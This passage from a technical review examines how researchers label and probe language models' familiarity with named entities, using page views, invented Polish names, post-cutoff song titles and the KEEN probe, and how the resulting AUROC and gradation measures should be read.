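The share also depends on how the questions are chosen. Gottesman and Geva used a second dataset, FActScore, which contains model-written biographies of 500 people and records whether each person's Wikipedia page supports each claim. For Washington, 74% of Pythia 12B's 35 claims were correct. This score and the 0.67 measure slightly different things, because the model determines which facts come up in a biography.

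These labels apply only to the model whose answers were used to make them. Gemma 2 9B may know players that the 2B model doesn't, so researchers have to question each new model separately. The labels also measure knowledge rather than recognition. If a model recognises a film title but gets every attribute wrong, the film counts as unknown, and the probe learns to give it a low score.

### Popularity as a stand-in for training exposure

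Popularity labels come from outside the model, so the same list works for every model. The usual measure is Wikipedia page views. It became established through PopQA, a dataset that Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They found that existing question sets were mostly about popular subjects. To include obscure ones, they sampled facts at random from Wikidata and turned them into about 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as "In what city was [subj] born?", where the entity's name replaces [subj].

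Mallen and colleagues reasoned that models memorise facts that people often discuss on the web, and that an entity's Wikipedia page views indicate how often people discuss it. Counting mentions in the training text would be more direct, but it would require linking names to entities across billions of tokens, and the developers of GPT-3 and several other models had not released their training text. Wikipedia provides page views for free.

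They tested ten models, the largest being GPT-3. The logarithm of page views correlated with whether an answer was correct at roughly 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3 and 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. On the 4,000 least popular questions, that version of GPT-3 was right only 19% of the time, barely better than the 15% for a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters. But accuracy was high on questions about which country a place is in, and did not rise with popularity, probably because models can often guess the country from the name. These models are now several generations old, so the results matter mainly as the original evidence that page views predict what a model has memorised.

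In the same year, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found, according to Mallen and colleagues, that models answered more accurately when the entities in the question and answer appeared together more often in the training text. A count of these joint appearances suits the study of right and wrong answers because it describes a particular fact, whereas page views describe the entity as a whole, which is closer to what a familiarity probe is meant to measure.

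Labels based on popularity can differ widely from labels based on a model's answers. In the KEEN set, page views correlated at only 0.25 to 0.32 with the share of correct answers, depending on the model. Gottesman and Geva used page-view totals rather than ranks or logarithms, so a few celebrities with very large totals may have lowered the correlation. Even so, a probe trained to predict popularity would measure something different from what KEEN measures.

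Some developers publish their training text, so researchers can now check page views against how often an entity is named in that text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often names appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the open OLMo models. They sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types (people, places, organisations, works of art and products), then kept the 200 most and 200 least frequent of each type. Across these 2,000 entities, the rank correlation between page views and the training-text counts averaged 0.755.

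This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the set leaves out entities of middling frequency. If page views separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the entities within each group at random, the rank correlation would still be 0.75, because the difference between the top and bottom halves of a ranking accounts for three quarters of its variance. Within the groups, the average correlation was 0.408 for the most frequent entities and only 0.101 for the least frequent. For the least frequent people it was 0.003. So page views separate very common names from very rare ones, but are almost useless for ordering the rare ones. If a familiarity score fails to rank obscure people by page views, the problem may be the page views rather than the score.

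Other comparisons give very different numbers. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.351 between page views and the frequency of names in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles. That sample has about 100 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a large model's training data, so counts for rare names are bound to be unreliable. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.70 across 22 models (range 0.51 to 0.85) between page views and the probability a model assigns to the tokens of a name. But a name can also be probable because it consists of ordinary words, so this measure doesn't reflect exposure alone either.

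The proxy can also go wrong when the page views and the model's training text are mostly in different languages. Brzezinka takes page views from the Polish Wikipedia, which show whom Polish readers look up. A writer popular with those readers may hardly appear in the training text of a model built mainly on other languages.

Brzezinka's page views cover a recent twelve-month period, but the models stopped training earlier. An athlete who became famous after training ended would have many page views but appear rarely in the training data. Mozafari and colleagues avoid this problem by ending their page-view count in December 2024, when the OLMo training text ends. They give Greenland as an example of an entity that may have become much more popular since then.

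Shared names cause a different problem, because a page-view count belongs to one article but the model receives only a string of tokens. The computer scientist Michael I. Jordan has his own article and page views, yet a prompt that calls him "Michael Jordan" produces the same activations at the name as a prompt about the basketball player. Counting strings in the training text doesn't solve this, since a search for "us" as a name for the United States would also find the pronoun. Mozafari and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to remove such ambiguous aliases before counting.

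Other public statistics may not help much. Brzezinka got nearly identical results with sitelinks, which count the Wikipedia editions and related sites that have a page on the entity. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a hallucination benchmark, combines page views with six other statistics, including the length of the entity's page and the number of references for its facts. It gives more weight to the ones that better indicate whether a model will answer accurately. This weighting may be sensible for rating how hard questions are, but it mixes answer-based labels into a measure of popularity.

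### Real and invented names

The simplest labels come from choosing names that are famous, obscure or invented, without using model answers or page views. Brzezinka's first Polish set has 42 names of each kind in each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), or 504 in total. The famous names include the ski jumper Adam Małysz, Warsaw and Chopin. The obscure ones belong to lower-league athletes, small villages and minor authors and performers. Brzezinka presumes that the famous names appeared often in the models' training data and that the models can't describe the obscure ones.

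Famous names differ from invented ones in being both well known and real, so a probe that separates the two groups could be using either difference. Comparing famous with obscure names rules out existence as the explanation, since both are real. Obscure and invented names differ little in familiarity, so a score that measured only familiarity should hardly separate them. The obscure names are therefore the most useful part of the set, even though the main comparison leaves them out.

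An invented name has to look Polish, refer to no real person or place, and be about as long as the famous names. Brzezinka filtered a pool of candidates automatically, then checked by hand whether each name was well formed, easy to confuse with a real one, or the name of someone notable. For cities, writers and musicians, Brzezinka also searched the web for each name. A few of the 168 invented names may still belong to real people or places, but this would do little harm, because a model is unlikely to have learned about any so obscure.

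Length matters because tokenizers tend to split rare strings into more tokens, and a probe might learn to count them. Under the tokenizer of the two smaller Bielik models, famous athletes' names average 3.19 tokens and invented ones 3.90. Token count alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.681, or 0.612 under the larger models' tokenizer. For writers and musicians, it separates them at or very near chance. For cities, the AUROC is 0.637 under the smaller models' tokenizer, because several major cities have single-token names and no invented town does.

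Brzezinka built a second set because even the smallest model's probe separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, which left no room to compare models. The second set covers the same four domains, and its real entities come from Wikidata searches for Polish people and places that have a page on the Polish Wikipedia. Brzezinka identified each entity by its QID, a unique Wikidata code, so that page views could not come from a namesake or from a page listing several people of the same name. Each domain has 300 real entities, split by page views into ten equal groups (deciles), and 60 invented names, for a total of 1,200 real entities and 240 invented ones.

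Brzezinka checked that each invented name didn't exist by looking for a page with exactly that title and running a full-text search. Brzezinka also used token counts to choose the names. In every domain, token counts alone distinguished real from invented names with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.57 under the tokenizers of the smallest and largest Bielik models, so the real and invented names were more closely matched than for the athletes in the first set.

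Matching token counts does not make the names equally natural. A simple classifier given only short sequences of letters can tell real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.786, so a probe that did no better could be relying entirely on spelling. The lowest decile includes pages with no views, and page views cannot rank those entities against each other. Every real entity has a Wikipedia page, so the set does not cover the many people who are too obscure to have one.

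The training labels also mix being real with being popular. Brzezinka trains the probe with the three most popular deciles as positive examples and the invented names as negative ones, and acknowledges that this ties the score to popularity from the start. If the positive examples came evenly from all ten deciles, training would push the probe to score an obscure village as high as Warsaw.

Fiction separates existence from familiarity more clearly. Sherlock Holmes never existed, but there is a great deal of text about him. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares statements about entities from well-known fiction with statements about synthetic entities, whose names are filtered to avoid overlap with existing ones. Neither group is real, so a probe could not separate them by detecting existence, but it might react to unusual spelling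 in the synthetic names.

### Real names missing from the training text

Researchers can test a model on unfamiliar names without inventing them by using names that appeared after its training ended. Ferrando and colleagues collected 283 titles of songs released after August 2024, which they treat as the models' knowledge cutoff. Songwriters chose these titles, so the titles should show no signs of having been invented by a researcher. In all three models tested, the latent for unknown names was active on more than half of the titles.

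One weakness is that new songs can have old titles. Many older songs are called "Home", for example, so a model could recognise the title of a new song called "Home" even if the song never appeared in its training data. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may overlap with the training data. The set may also stop working for later models, which may have been trained on text about the songs. Athletes or writers who became known only recently could provide a similar test, and Brzezinka suggests following up the Polish sets with entities from after the cutoff.

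Another option is to find real people whose names rarely appear in a large body of text. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) starts with up to 10,000 names from documents that an earlier check had not flagged as part of the training text. It keeps rare names that appear in at least three documents, searches for them in a much larger corpus, and removes people whom the documents mention only in passing. This leaves 156 names. The evidence that these people are unfamiliar comes from searching text rather than from guessing based on low popularity. But it covers only the corpus searched, and a model trained on other text may have learned about some of them.

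The main sets differ as follows:

| Set | Size | Entity types | Label | Prompt language | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues, Wikidata set | 34,734 entities | Basketball players, films, cities, songs | At least two attributes right, or all wrong | English | Lucky guesses can count as knowledge |
| Ferrando and colleagues, recent songs | 283 titles | Songs | Released after the cutoff | English | Titles may repeat older ones |
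| Gottesman and Geva, KEEN | 3,472 entities | Varied subjects from PopQA | Share of questions answered correctly | English | Only about five questions per entity |
| Mallen and colleagues, PopQA | About 14,000 questions | Subjects of 16 types of fact | Page views | English | Page views change and only approximate exposure |
| Mozafari and colleagues | 2,000 entities | People, places, organisations, art, products | Frequency in training text | English | No entities of medium frequency |
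| Brzezinka, first set | 504 names | Athletes, cities, writers, musicians | Famous, obscure or invented | Polish | Only 42 names per group |
| Brzezinka, second set | 1,440 names | Athletes, cities, writers, musicians | Page-view decile, or invented | Polish | Spelling gives away many invented names |

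## Telling known names from unknown and invented ones

Activations separate famous names from invented ones almost perfectly in the first Polish set, which has 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four domains. Brzezinka tested four Bielik models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. At the best layer, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 across the domains, and the better of the two dispersion measures reached 0.95 to 1.00. For athletes in the smallest model, the probe scored 0.991, which means it misordered about 16 of the 1,764 possible pairs of one famous and one invented athlete.

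The model's output separates known from unknown names much less accurately than its activations do. Brzezinka measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the possible first tokens of its answer, which gave an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.83 for athletes. Sampling five answers and measuring how much they differed in meaning gave 0.71 to 0.83, but took five times as much computation.

### Why the first comparison is easy

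Tests that compare known names with invented ones leave out names of intermediate familiarity. A model has probably read about Robert Lewandowski many thousands of times and never about Roman Lewandowicz, so almost any readout can tell them apart. When Galeone and colleagues compared 50 questions about invented entities with 50 about real ones in Gemma 2 2B, a linear probe was perfect from layer 5 of 26 onwards, and so was a single attention head. One neuron was right 88% of the time. A test that even the smallest model passes can't show whether larger models recognise more names.

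Brzezinka's second set is harder because its real entities cover the whole range of page views, down to pages that nobody had visited in a year. Brzezinka tested the largest model of each of four families on 240 real and 80 invented names that were not in the probe's training data. PLLuM is a family of Llama and Mistral models further trained on Polish text.

| Model | Probe AUROC | 95% interval | Dispersion AUROC |
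|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.934 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.746 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.903 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 0.83–0.91 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0.81–0.91 | 0.666 |

In Qwen3-14B, the probe puts 14% of the pairs in the wrong order. Dispersion does much worse here than on the first set, so it seems to need a strong contrast between the two groups.

A probe can score lower here without being faulty. If a model has never read about some village of forty people, a perfect measure of familiarity should rate the village about as low as an invented one, so the measure's AUROC on this set would be below 1. A probe could exceed that limit only by using something other than familiarity, most obviously spelling.

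### Is the probe detecting odd spelling?

Invented names may contain unusual letter sequences or unlikely pairings of first name and surname. A probe could learn to spot these without using anything the model has learned about particular people. Comparing only real names avoids this problem. The table shows the better dispersion measure for athletes in the first set, across all three comparisons.

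| Model | Famous and invented | Famous and obscure | Obscure and invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 |

Dispersion separates famous athletes from obscure real ones about as well as from invented ones. The probe does even better, scoring 0.998 to 1.000. This is the best evidence in the first set because all of these names are real. Name length doesn't explain the separation. Under the tokenizer of the two larger models, token counts separate famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of only 0.518, yet dispersion in the 7B model separates them perfectly. The main result therefore holds almost unchanged under this control, but it is about whether a person is famous rather than whether they exist.

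Similarly, Galeone and colleagues report that one attention head in Gemma 2 2B separated common from obscure real entities with an AUROC of 0.993. Most of their comparisons use only 20 to 55 questions per group, too few to make the third decimal place reliable.

The results in the last column of the table are harder to explain by familiarity, because the models know next to nothing about either group. A pure measure of familiarity should score near 0.5, but Brzezinka reports the best layer and the better of two measures, which raises the benchmark to the permutation floor of just over 0.70. The 1.5B model's 0.699 could therefore be chance, but the results for the 7B and 11B models could not. The trained probe separates the groups better still, scoring 0.819 to 0.913.

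So the activations do carry some trace of a name being invented. Part of it may be real familiarity, since even a third-division goalkeeper appears on a few web pages. Brzezinka treats 0.70 to 0.82 as an upper bound on what spelling and plausibility contribute to the main dispersion result. This is reasonable but not strict, because the main comparison offers a length clue that the comparison of obscure and invented names lacks. Under the smaller models' tokenizer, token counts help somewhat in separating famous from invented athletes, but hardly at all in separating obscure from invented ones (0.515). For the probe, the corresponding bound is as high as 0.913, which rules out very little. The argument against spelling has to rest on the comparison of real names.

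#### Token counts and letter sequences

Brzezinka matched the names in the second set for token count, and the match holds under the tokenizers of all four model families: token count alone gives an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.52, which is about chance. Length therefore explains essentially none of the probes' AUROC of 0.859 to 0.934.

Letter sequences explain more, since the best classifier based on character n-grams (short runs of letters) reached 0.786. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* proposes counting a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats a classifier given features of the question text. By that rule, the probe's margin over 0.786 is the evidence, and it is 0.148 for Bielik 11B and 0.073 for Qwen3-14B. Even the lower end of Qwen's interval, 0.81, is above the n-gram result.

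Brzezinka describes 0.786 as the ceiling for how much the naturalness of a name can reveal, but it is the ceiling only for these particular classifiers. A language model has been trained on far more Polish than a classifier fitted to a few hundred names, and may be much better at detecting surnames that look wrong. Some of the remaining margin could therefore come from spelling. Brzezinka acknowledges that the set does not control for how common the parts of each name are, or for how plausibly they follow Polish word formation.

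Comparing models helps test whether the probe detects familiarity or spelling, because a name is spelled the same for every model. Brzezinka also ran the first set through two Gemma-4 models, which were not built mainly for Polish. Averaged over the domains, the probe's AUROC for famous and invented names was 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.91 in the larger, well below Bielik's. The differences between domains fit familiarity much better than spelling. A weaker grasp of Polish spelling should affect all the domains alike, but Dispersion stayed at 0.92 to 1.00 for cities and writers and fell to between 0.66 and 0.87 for athletes and musicians, whose famous members are the least known outside Poland. Gemma also did poorly on questions about the athletes: the larger model answered correctly in all five attempts for only 7 of the 42 famous ones.

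#### New song titles and predictable tokens

Ferrando and colleagues tested their latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models were trained, so they didn't need names made up by researchers. Each percentage is the share of titles on which a latent was active.

| Latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| For unknown names | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| For known names | 6% | 22% | 13% |

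The latents tend to respond as expected in all three models. But in the Gemma models, the latent for unknown names missed nearly half of the titles, so it would be unreliable for flagging any single song. Some of the missed titles may already belong to older songs.

They also considered whether the latents respond to predictability. The token "Jordan" is easy to predict after "Michael", whereas the end of an unfamiliar name is not. They compared each latent's activation on ordinary web text with the probability the model had given the token in advance. No correlation exceeded 0.067, so they concluded that predictability can't explain the latents.

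This test is weaker than it looks, because a latent that is rarely active can't correlate strongly with anything that varies over all tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the latent for known names is active on 0.6% of tokens. If it were simply on or off, its correlation $r$ would depend on the share $p$ of tokens where it is on, and on how many standard deviations $d$ more predictable those tokens are than the rest:

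$$r = d\sqrt{p(1-p)}, \qquad d = \frac{0.067}{\sqrt{0.006 \times 0.994}} \approx 0.87$$

That is a large difference. The same calculation gives about 0.66 for the corresponding latent in Gemma 2 9B, but only about 0.07 for the one in Llama 3.1 8B, and zero for Gemma 2 2B's latent for unknown names. Predictability could therefore explain part of how the two Gemma latents for known names behave, but not the latents in general. Even for those two, it may not be an alternative to familiarity, because "Jordan" is predictable partly because the model was trained on text about Michael Jordan.

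#### What the activations contain

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) takes the difference between the vectors of a real and an invented name and translates it into vocabulary tokens. The tokens on the real name's side include "alternating", as in alternating current, for Nikola Tesla, and "radio" and "rad" for Marie Curie. The tokens on the invented name's side are only fragments of the name itself. The pattern held when the real and invented names had the same number of tokens.

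A probe can therefore use a better signal than spelling, because the vectors for a real name also contain facts about the entity. Tesla and Curie are extreme cases, however, and the presence of these facts doesn't prove that a given probe relies on them. A probe trained on the same vectors could still give weight to fragments of the name.

### From one kind of entity to another

A familiarity detector should work for cities as well as for players. Ferrando and colleagues selected for this by choosing latents on their worst result across players, films, cities and songs. This did not guarantee that any latent would do well on all four, but they found several that did, mostly in the middle layers. The best latents in earlier layers were more specialised. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, where they used sparse autoencoders from a different research group.

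Brzezinka's probes are a stronger test because each was trained on a single domain, such as athletes, and then used unchanged to separate famous from invented names in another, such as musicians. Averaged over all pairs of different domains, the AUROC was 0.987 in the 1.5B model, 0.959 in the 4.5B, 0.919 in the 7B and 0.931 in the 11B. Among athletes, writers and musicians, it was always between 0.985 and 0.998. The transfer between domains also counts against a simple spelling explanation of the results for cities, because a clue specific to Polish surnames would be of little use on town names.

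All the large drops involved cities. The worst were in the 7B model, where a probe trained on cities scored 0.637 on athletes, and in the 11B model, where one trained on cities scored 0.652 on musicians. In these tests, both the kind of entity and the question changed, from "what is" to "who is". When the neutral question was used for both writers and cities, probes trained on writers scored 0.999 to 1.000 on cities in every model.

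The shared question did not solve the problem in the opposite direction. Probes trained on cities and tested on writers scored 0.978 in the 1.5B model, 0.918 in the 4.5B, 0.825 in the 7B and 0.816 in the 11B. Brzezinka suggests that the vectors for places vary less than those for people, so a probe fitted to them generalises less well, but did not test this. Token counts are an unlikely cause, because the drop is largest in the two models whose tokenizer gives famous and invented cities almost the same counts. A probe for general use should be trained on people or a mixture of domains rather than on cities alone.

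The good results may also depend on how familiar a model is with the training names. In the two Gemma-4 models, cross-domain AUROC averaged only 0.74 and 0.77. Brzezinka attributes this to the weak signal for Polish athletes and musicians, which gives the probe little to learn from.

### From one question language to another

Probes might also depend on the language of the question, given the effect of "who is" and "what is". Brzezinka trained probes on the Polish question and tested them on "Who is ...?" in English, and vice versa, leaving the names in Polish. In four Bielik and two Gemma-4 models, the probes kept 96 to 101% of their AUROC when separating famous names from invented ones, and 92 to 100% when separating famous names from obscure ones. A figure above 100% means that a probe did slightly better in the other language.

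This experiment used the same names to train and test the probes, so a probe could score well by memorising the vectors of 84 names, provided that the English question changed those vectors only a little. Brzezinka therefore repeated the test with names that the probe had not been trained on in either language. On these names, probes on the Bielik models kept 98 to 100% of the AUROC they reached without a change of language, while probes on the two Gemma-4 models kept only 74 to 93%.

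These percentages understate the loss, because a useless probe still has an AUROC of 0.5. If a probe scores 0.90 within one language and keeps 74% of that in the other, it scores 0.67 there. Its advantage over chance has shrunk by more than half, from 0.40 to 0.17. For Bielik, then, the probe detects something about the name that barely depends on the surrounding language. For Gemma-4, part of the first result probably came from having seen the same names before.

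Gemma seems to have trouble with the Polish names themselves rather than with Polish questions. If the questions were the problem, asking them in English should have improved the separation within English, but on average the AUROC fell slightly, by between 0.001 and 0.034.

Translating only the words around a name is also a mild change. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) translated whole questions from English into seven other languages. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, where probes transferred best between languages, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate on English questions and 79% accurate on Khmer ones. Transfer was worst at layer 3. Early layers still represent the particular words of each language, while later layers represent the content in a form that is more shared across languages.

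The study's main labels mark whether a question rests on a false premise, not whether the model is familiar with the names in it. A model can know both names in "When did Google release ChatGPT?" well. The study therefore supports reading activations from the middle layers when users write in several languages, but it doesn't show how much worse a familiarity probe would perform in Khmer.

### Familiar is not the same as real

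Being familiar to a model and existing in the world are separate properties, which gives four combinations:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Robert Lewandowski | a third-division goalkeeper |
| Not real | Sherlock Holmes | Roman Lewandowicz |

Brzezinka's sets cover three of the cells but not the one with Sherlock Holmes. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* compares the two cells in the bottom row across 21 models. Its familiar statements come from well-known fiction, and one places Bikini Bottom, a city in a children's cartoon, in the Pacific Ocean. Its unfamiliar statements are synthetic, and one places the city of Norminsk in Jamoates.

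In the experiment, each model first classified true statements, such as one placing the city of Surat in India, as true, false or neither. It then classified them again after a list of 100 fictional or synthetic statements. The result was the share of true statements that the model had accepted the first time but rejected the second. For statements about cities, the median share was 0.27 after fictional statements, but 0.51 and 0.53 after two kinds of synthetic ones. For word definitions, it was 0.34 after fictional statements, but 0.49 and 0.67 after synthetic ones. The difference was less clear for medical statements.

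Spelling could again explain the difference, but the study partly controls for it. The synthetic set that produced the 0.53 for cities and the 0.67 for definitions has approximately the same letter-pair frequencies as the fictional statements, so letter pairs alone do not explain the difference. The fictional statements were also more predictable to the models, token by token, than the synthetic ones, which supports the assumption that the fictional names appeared in the training data.

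Familiarity may act indirectly here. A model that recognises Bikini Bottom can tell that the list is about fiction and ignore it when judging a statement about India, whereas a list of unknown places offers no such hint. That would still be an effect of recognising the names, but not the same as having a familiarity score for each one.

The evidence from activations is much weaker. The study trained probes to separate true statements from all others, then retrained them with the fictional or synthetic statements relabelled as true. For cities, retraining changed the classification of fewer than 2% of the true statements that the probe had previously classified as true, and the differences between fictional and synthetic statements were small and inconsistent. The probes were also trained to detect truth, not familiarity, so the results don't show how a familiarity probe would score Sherlock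 Holmes. If such a probe does measure familiarity, he should score close to Lewandowski.

The same distinction limits what a user can infer from a low score. Across the four domains of the first Polish set, dispersion separated obscure real names from invented ones with an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.82. Brzezinka concludes that dispersion can flag a name the model doesn't recognise, for example to trigger a web search, but that nobody should use it to decide whether the person exists.

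## Familiarity as a matter of degree

A score can separate every real name from every invented one without measuring how well known the real ones are. The table gives two hypothetical scores for five real people and three invented ones.

| Name | Page views | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (real) | 100,000 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| B (real) | 20,000 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| C (real) | 3,000 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
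| D (real) | 400 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| E (real) | 50 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| F (invented) | none | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| G (invented) | none | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| H (invented) | none | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Score 1 puts all the real people above all the invented ones, so its AUROC is 1. But among the real people, D comes first and B last. The squared rank differences are 1, 9, 0, 9 and 1, which add up to 20, so the rank correlation with page views is

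$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 20}{5 \times 24} = 0$$

Score 2 ranks the real people exactly by page views, so its correlation is 1. It places E below the invented F, which counts as an error on one of 15 pairs and lowers its AUROC to 0.93. This ranking may not be a mistake, because a model could know as little about E as about F.

Gradation is the rank correlation between a familiarity score and popularity among real entities. It can be low even when AUROC is high. In Brzezinka's follow-up study, the probe for Bielik 11B has an AUROC of 0.934 for separating real names from invented ones and a gradation of 0.57. For Gemma-4-12B, the AUROC is still 0.871, but the gradation is only 0.09. Bielik's average score rises through the whole range of popularity, whereas Gemma's is higher for real names than for invented ones but hardly changes between the least and most popular real names.

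Gemma's curve is flat, with its probe scoring the least-viewed villages and people almost as high as the most popular entities. A pure measure of familiarity should score these obscure entities about as low as invented names. The probe may be relying largely on how natural the names look.

### Predicting how much a model knows about an entity

Entities can be placed on scales other than popularity. Gottesman and Geva's KEEN probe predicts the share of questions about an entity that the model will answer correctly. They tested it on 694 entities that were not in the probe's training data. The table shows the Pearson correlations of its scores, and of some simpler predictors, with the true shares. Pearson correlation compares values rather than ranks.

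| Model | KEEN | Last attention output | Last MLP output | Page views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

The two middle columns come from probes that read only what the last attention or MLP sublayer adds to the residual stream. KEEN, which reads the whole residual stream, does better in every comparison.

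Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, which here is 34 to 46%. Some of the rest is noise in the labels. Suppose the true shares range evenly from 0 to 1 and each label comes from five independent questions. The true shares then have a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, and chance adds another 1/30, or 0.033. Even a perfect probe would correlate with such labels at only

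$$\sqrt{\frac{0.083}{0.083 + 0.033}} \approx 0.85$$

KEEN is therefore closer to the best possible result than its correlations suggest, although it still leaves a good deal unexplained.

Gottesman and Geva also trained KEEN on biographies written by Pythia 12B and Vicuna 13B, using the share of claims that Wikipedia supports as the label. The correlations were 0.66 to 0.77, compared with about 0.36 for page views. These figures are less precise because the test covered only about 40 people, judging by the published significance levels. At that sample size, a measured correlation of 0.66 is compatible with a true value from about 0.45 to 0.8.

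The probe also works across the two tasks. When Gottesman and Geva trained it only on question answering and applied it to the biographies, its scores correlated with the biographies' accuracy at 0.60 to 0.62. Only one person appeared in both datasets, so the probe could not have succeeded by memorising names. The questions were often about films, songs and places, and asked for facts such as a genre or a director, which have little to do with a person's biography. KEEN therefore probably measures how much a model knows about an entity in general, rather than how well it handles certain types of question.

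KEEN's scores cover a narrower range than the labels. If a model answers at most half of the questions about an entity correctly, the score is usually between 0.1 and 0.5, and entities with nearly perfect accuracy tend to score well below 1. For example, LLaMA2 7B answered 67% of the questions about King John of England correctly, but his KEEN score was 0.51.

Gottesman and Geva suggest that a more complex probe might capture the missing variation. It might, but training by squared error compresses the range of scores anyway when the activations are only partly informative, because an extreme prediction incurs a large penalty when it is wrong. The compression leaves the order of the entities intact, but it means that a score of 0.6 can be high for KEEN.

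### Teaching a model about an entity

Gottesman and Geva also tested whether an entity's score rises when a model learns more about it, which these correlations do not show. For each of 20 entities, they fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of LLaMA2 7B on paragraphs from the entity's Wikipedia page. They then tested each copy with the KEEN probe they had trained on the original model. On average, the accuracy of answers about the entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18.

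Gottesman and Geva also scored 256 other entities in the fine-tuned models. The KEEN scores for these entities stayed about the same, so fine-tuning did not simply raise every score. But the models' accuracy on these entities fell, as often happens when a model learns new material, and the scores did not reflect this. They suspected that the facts were still in the activations and that the fine-tuned models were failing to use them.

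They checked this with one fine-tuned model and 85 entities for which accuracy had fallen but the KEEN score had not. They copied each entity's vector from the fine-tuned model's upper-middle layers into a late layer of either the original model or the fine-tuned model itself, then asked the questions again. For Alexander the Great, fine-tuning had lowered accuracy from 0.60 to 0.36, and copying the vector into either model raised it to 0.55.

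In this test, Gottesman and Geva copied from four different layers and counted a question as correct if any of the four produced the right answer. For the song "A Whole New World", the fine-tuned model reached an accuracy of 0.80 this way, twice the 0.40 that the original model had reached in ordinary questioning. Some of the recovery therefore comes from having four attempts, so the results overstate how many of the lost facts were still present, though many probably were.

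The fine-tuning experiment gives the most direct evidence that KEEN responds to learning, since the researchers changed what the model had read and the score changed as a result. The experiment can't separate recognition from knowledge, because the Wikipedia paragraphs both repeated the entity's name and gave facts about the entity. Fine-tuning on text that mentions a name often but contains few facts would help separate them.

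### Familiarity from one popularity decile to the next

Brzezinka's follow-up study directly measured degrees of familiarity in twelve models. A pilot on the first Polish set had found an average correlation of 0.75 between familiarity scores and page views, across six models and four domains. But half of the real names in that set are famous and half are obscure, so a score that only separated the two halves would also reach 0.75. Brzezinka reports that some correlation remained among the famous names alone. Still, the second set is a much better test because its real entities cover the whole range of page views.

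The probe's score is its estimated probability that a name is real. Brzezinka scored each name with a probe that had not been trained on that name. The table shows the gradation for each model, averaged over athletes, cities, writers and musicians.

| Model | Probe | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.351 | 0.367 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.431 | 0.434 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.441 | 0.405 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.567 | 0.381 |
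| PLLuM 4B | 0.294 | −0.002 |
| PLLuM 8B | 0.359 | 0.280 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.277 | 0.273 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.093 | 0.111 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.092 | 0.189 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.005 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.111 | 0.130 |

The probe's gradation is 0.28 to 0.57 in the two Polish-adapted families, Bielik and PLLuM, and at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Brzezinka also compared each popularity decile separately with the invented names. The separation clearly grew with popularity in 27 of the 48 combinations of model and domain, and clearly shrank in none.

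Model size alone doesn't produce this gradation. The gradation increases with size in Bielik but stays close to zero in Qwen3 from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest Bielik ranks Polish names by popularity much better than a Qwen model nine times its size.

#### Before and after Polish training

Differences in results between model families could have many other causes, since the families differ in design and training data. Two of the PLLuM models allow a closer comparison because Brzezinka also measured the original models they were built from.

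| Original model | Gradation | Polish-trained descendant | Gradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.102 | PLLuM 12B | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.193 | PLLuM 8B | 0.359 |

The models in each pair share the same architecture, tokenizer and size, so none of these can explain the increase. Dispersion also rose, by 0.094 and 0.223. Brzezinka attributes the change to the Polish text alone, but the PLLuM models had also gone through their developers' instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and may account for part of the change.

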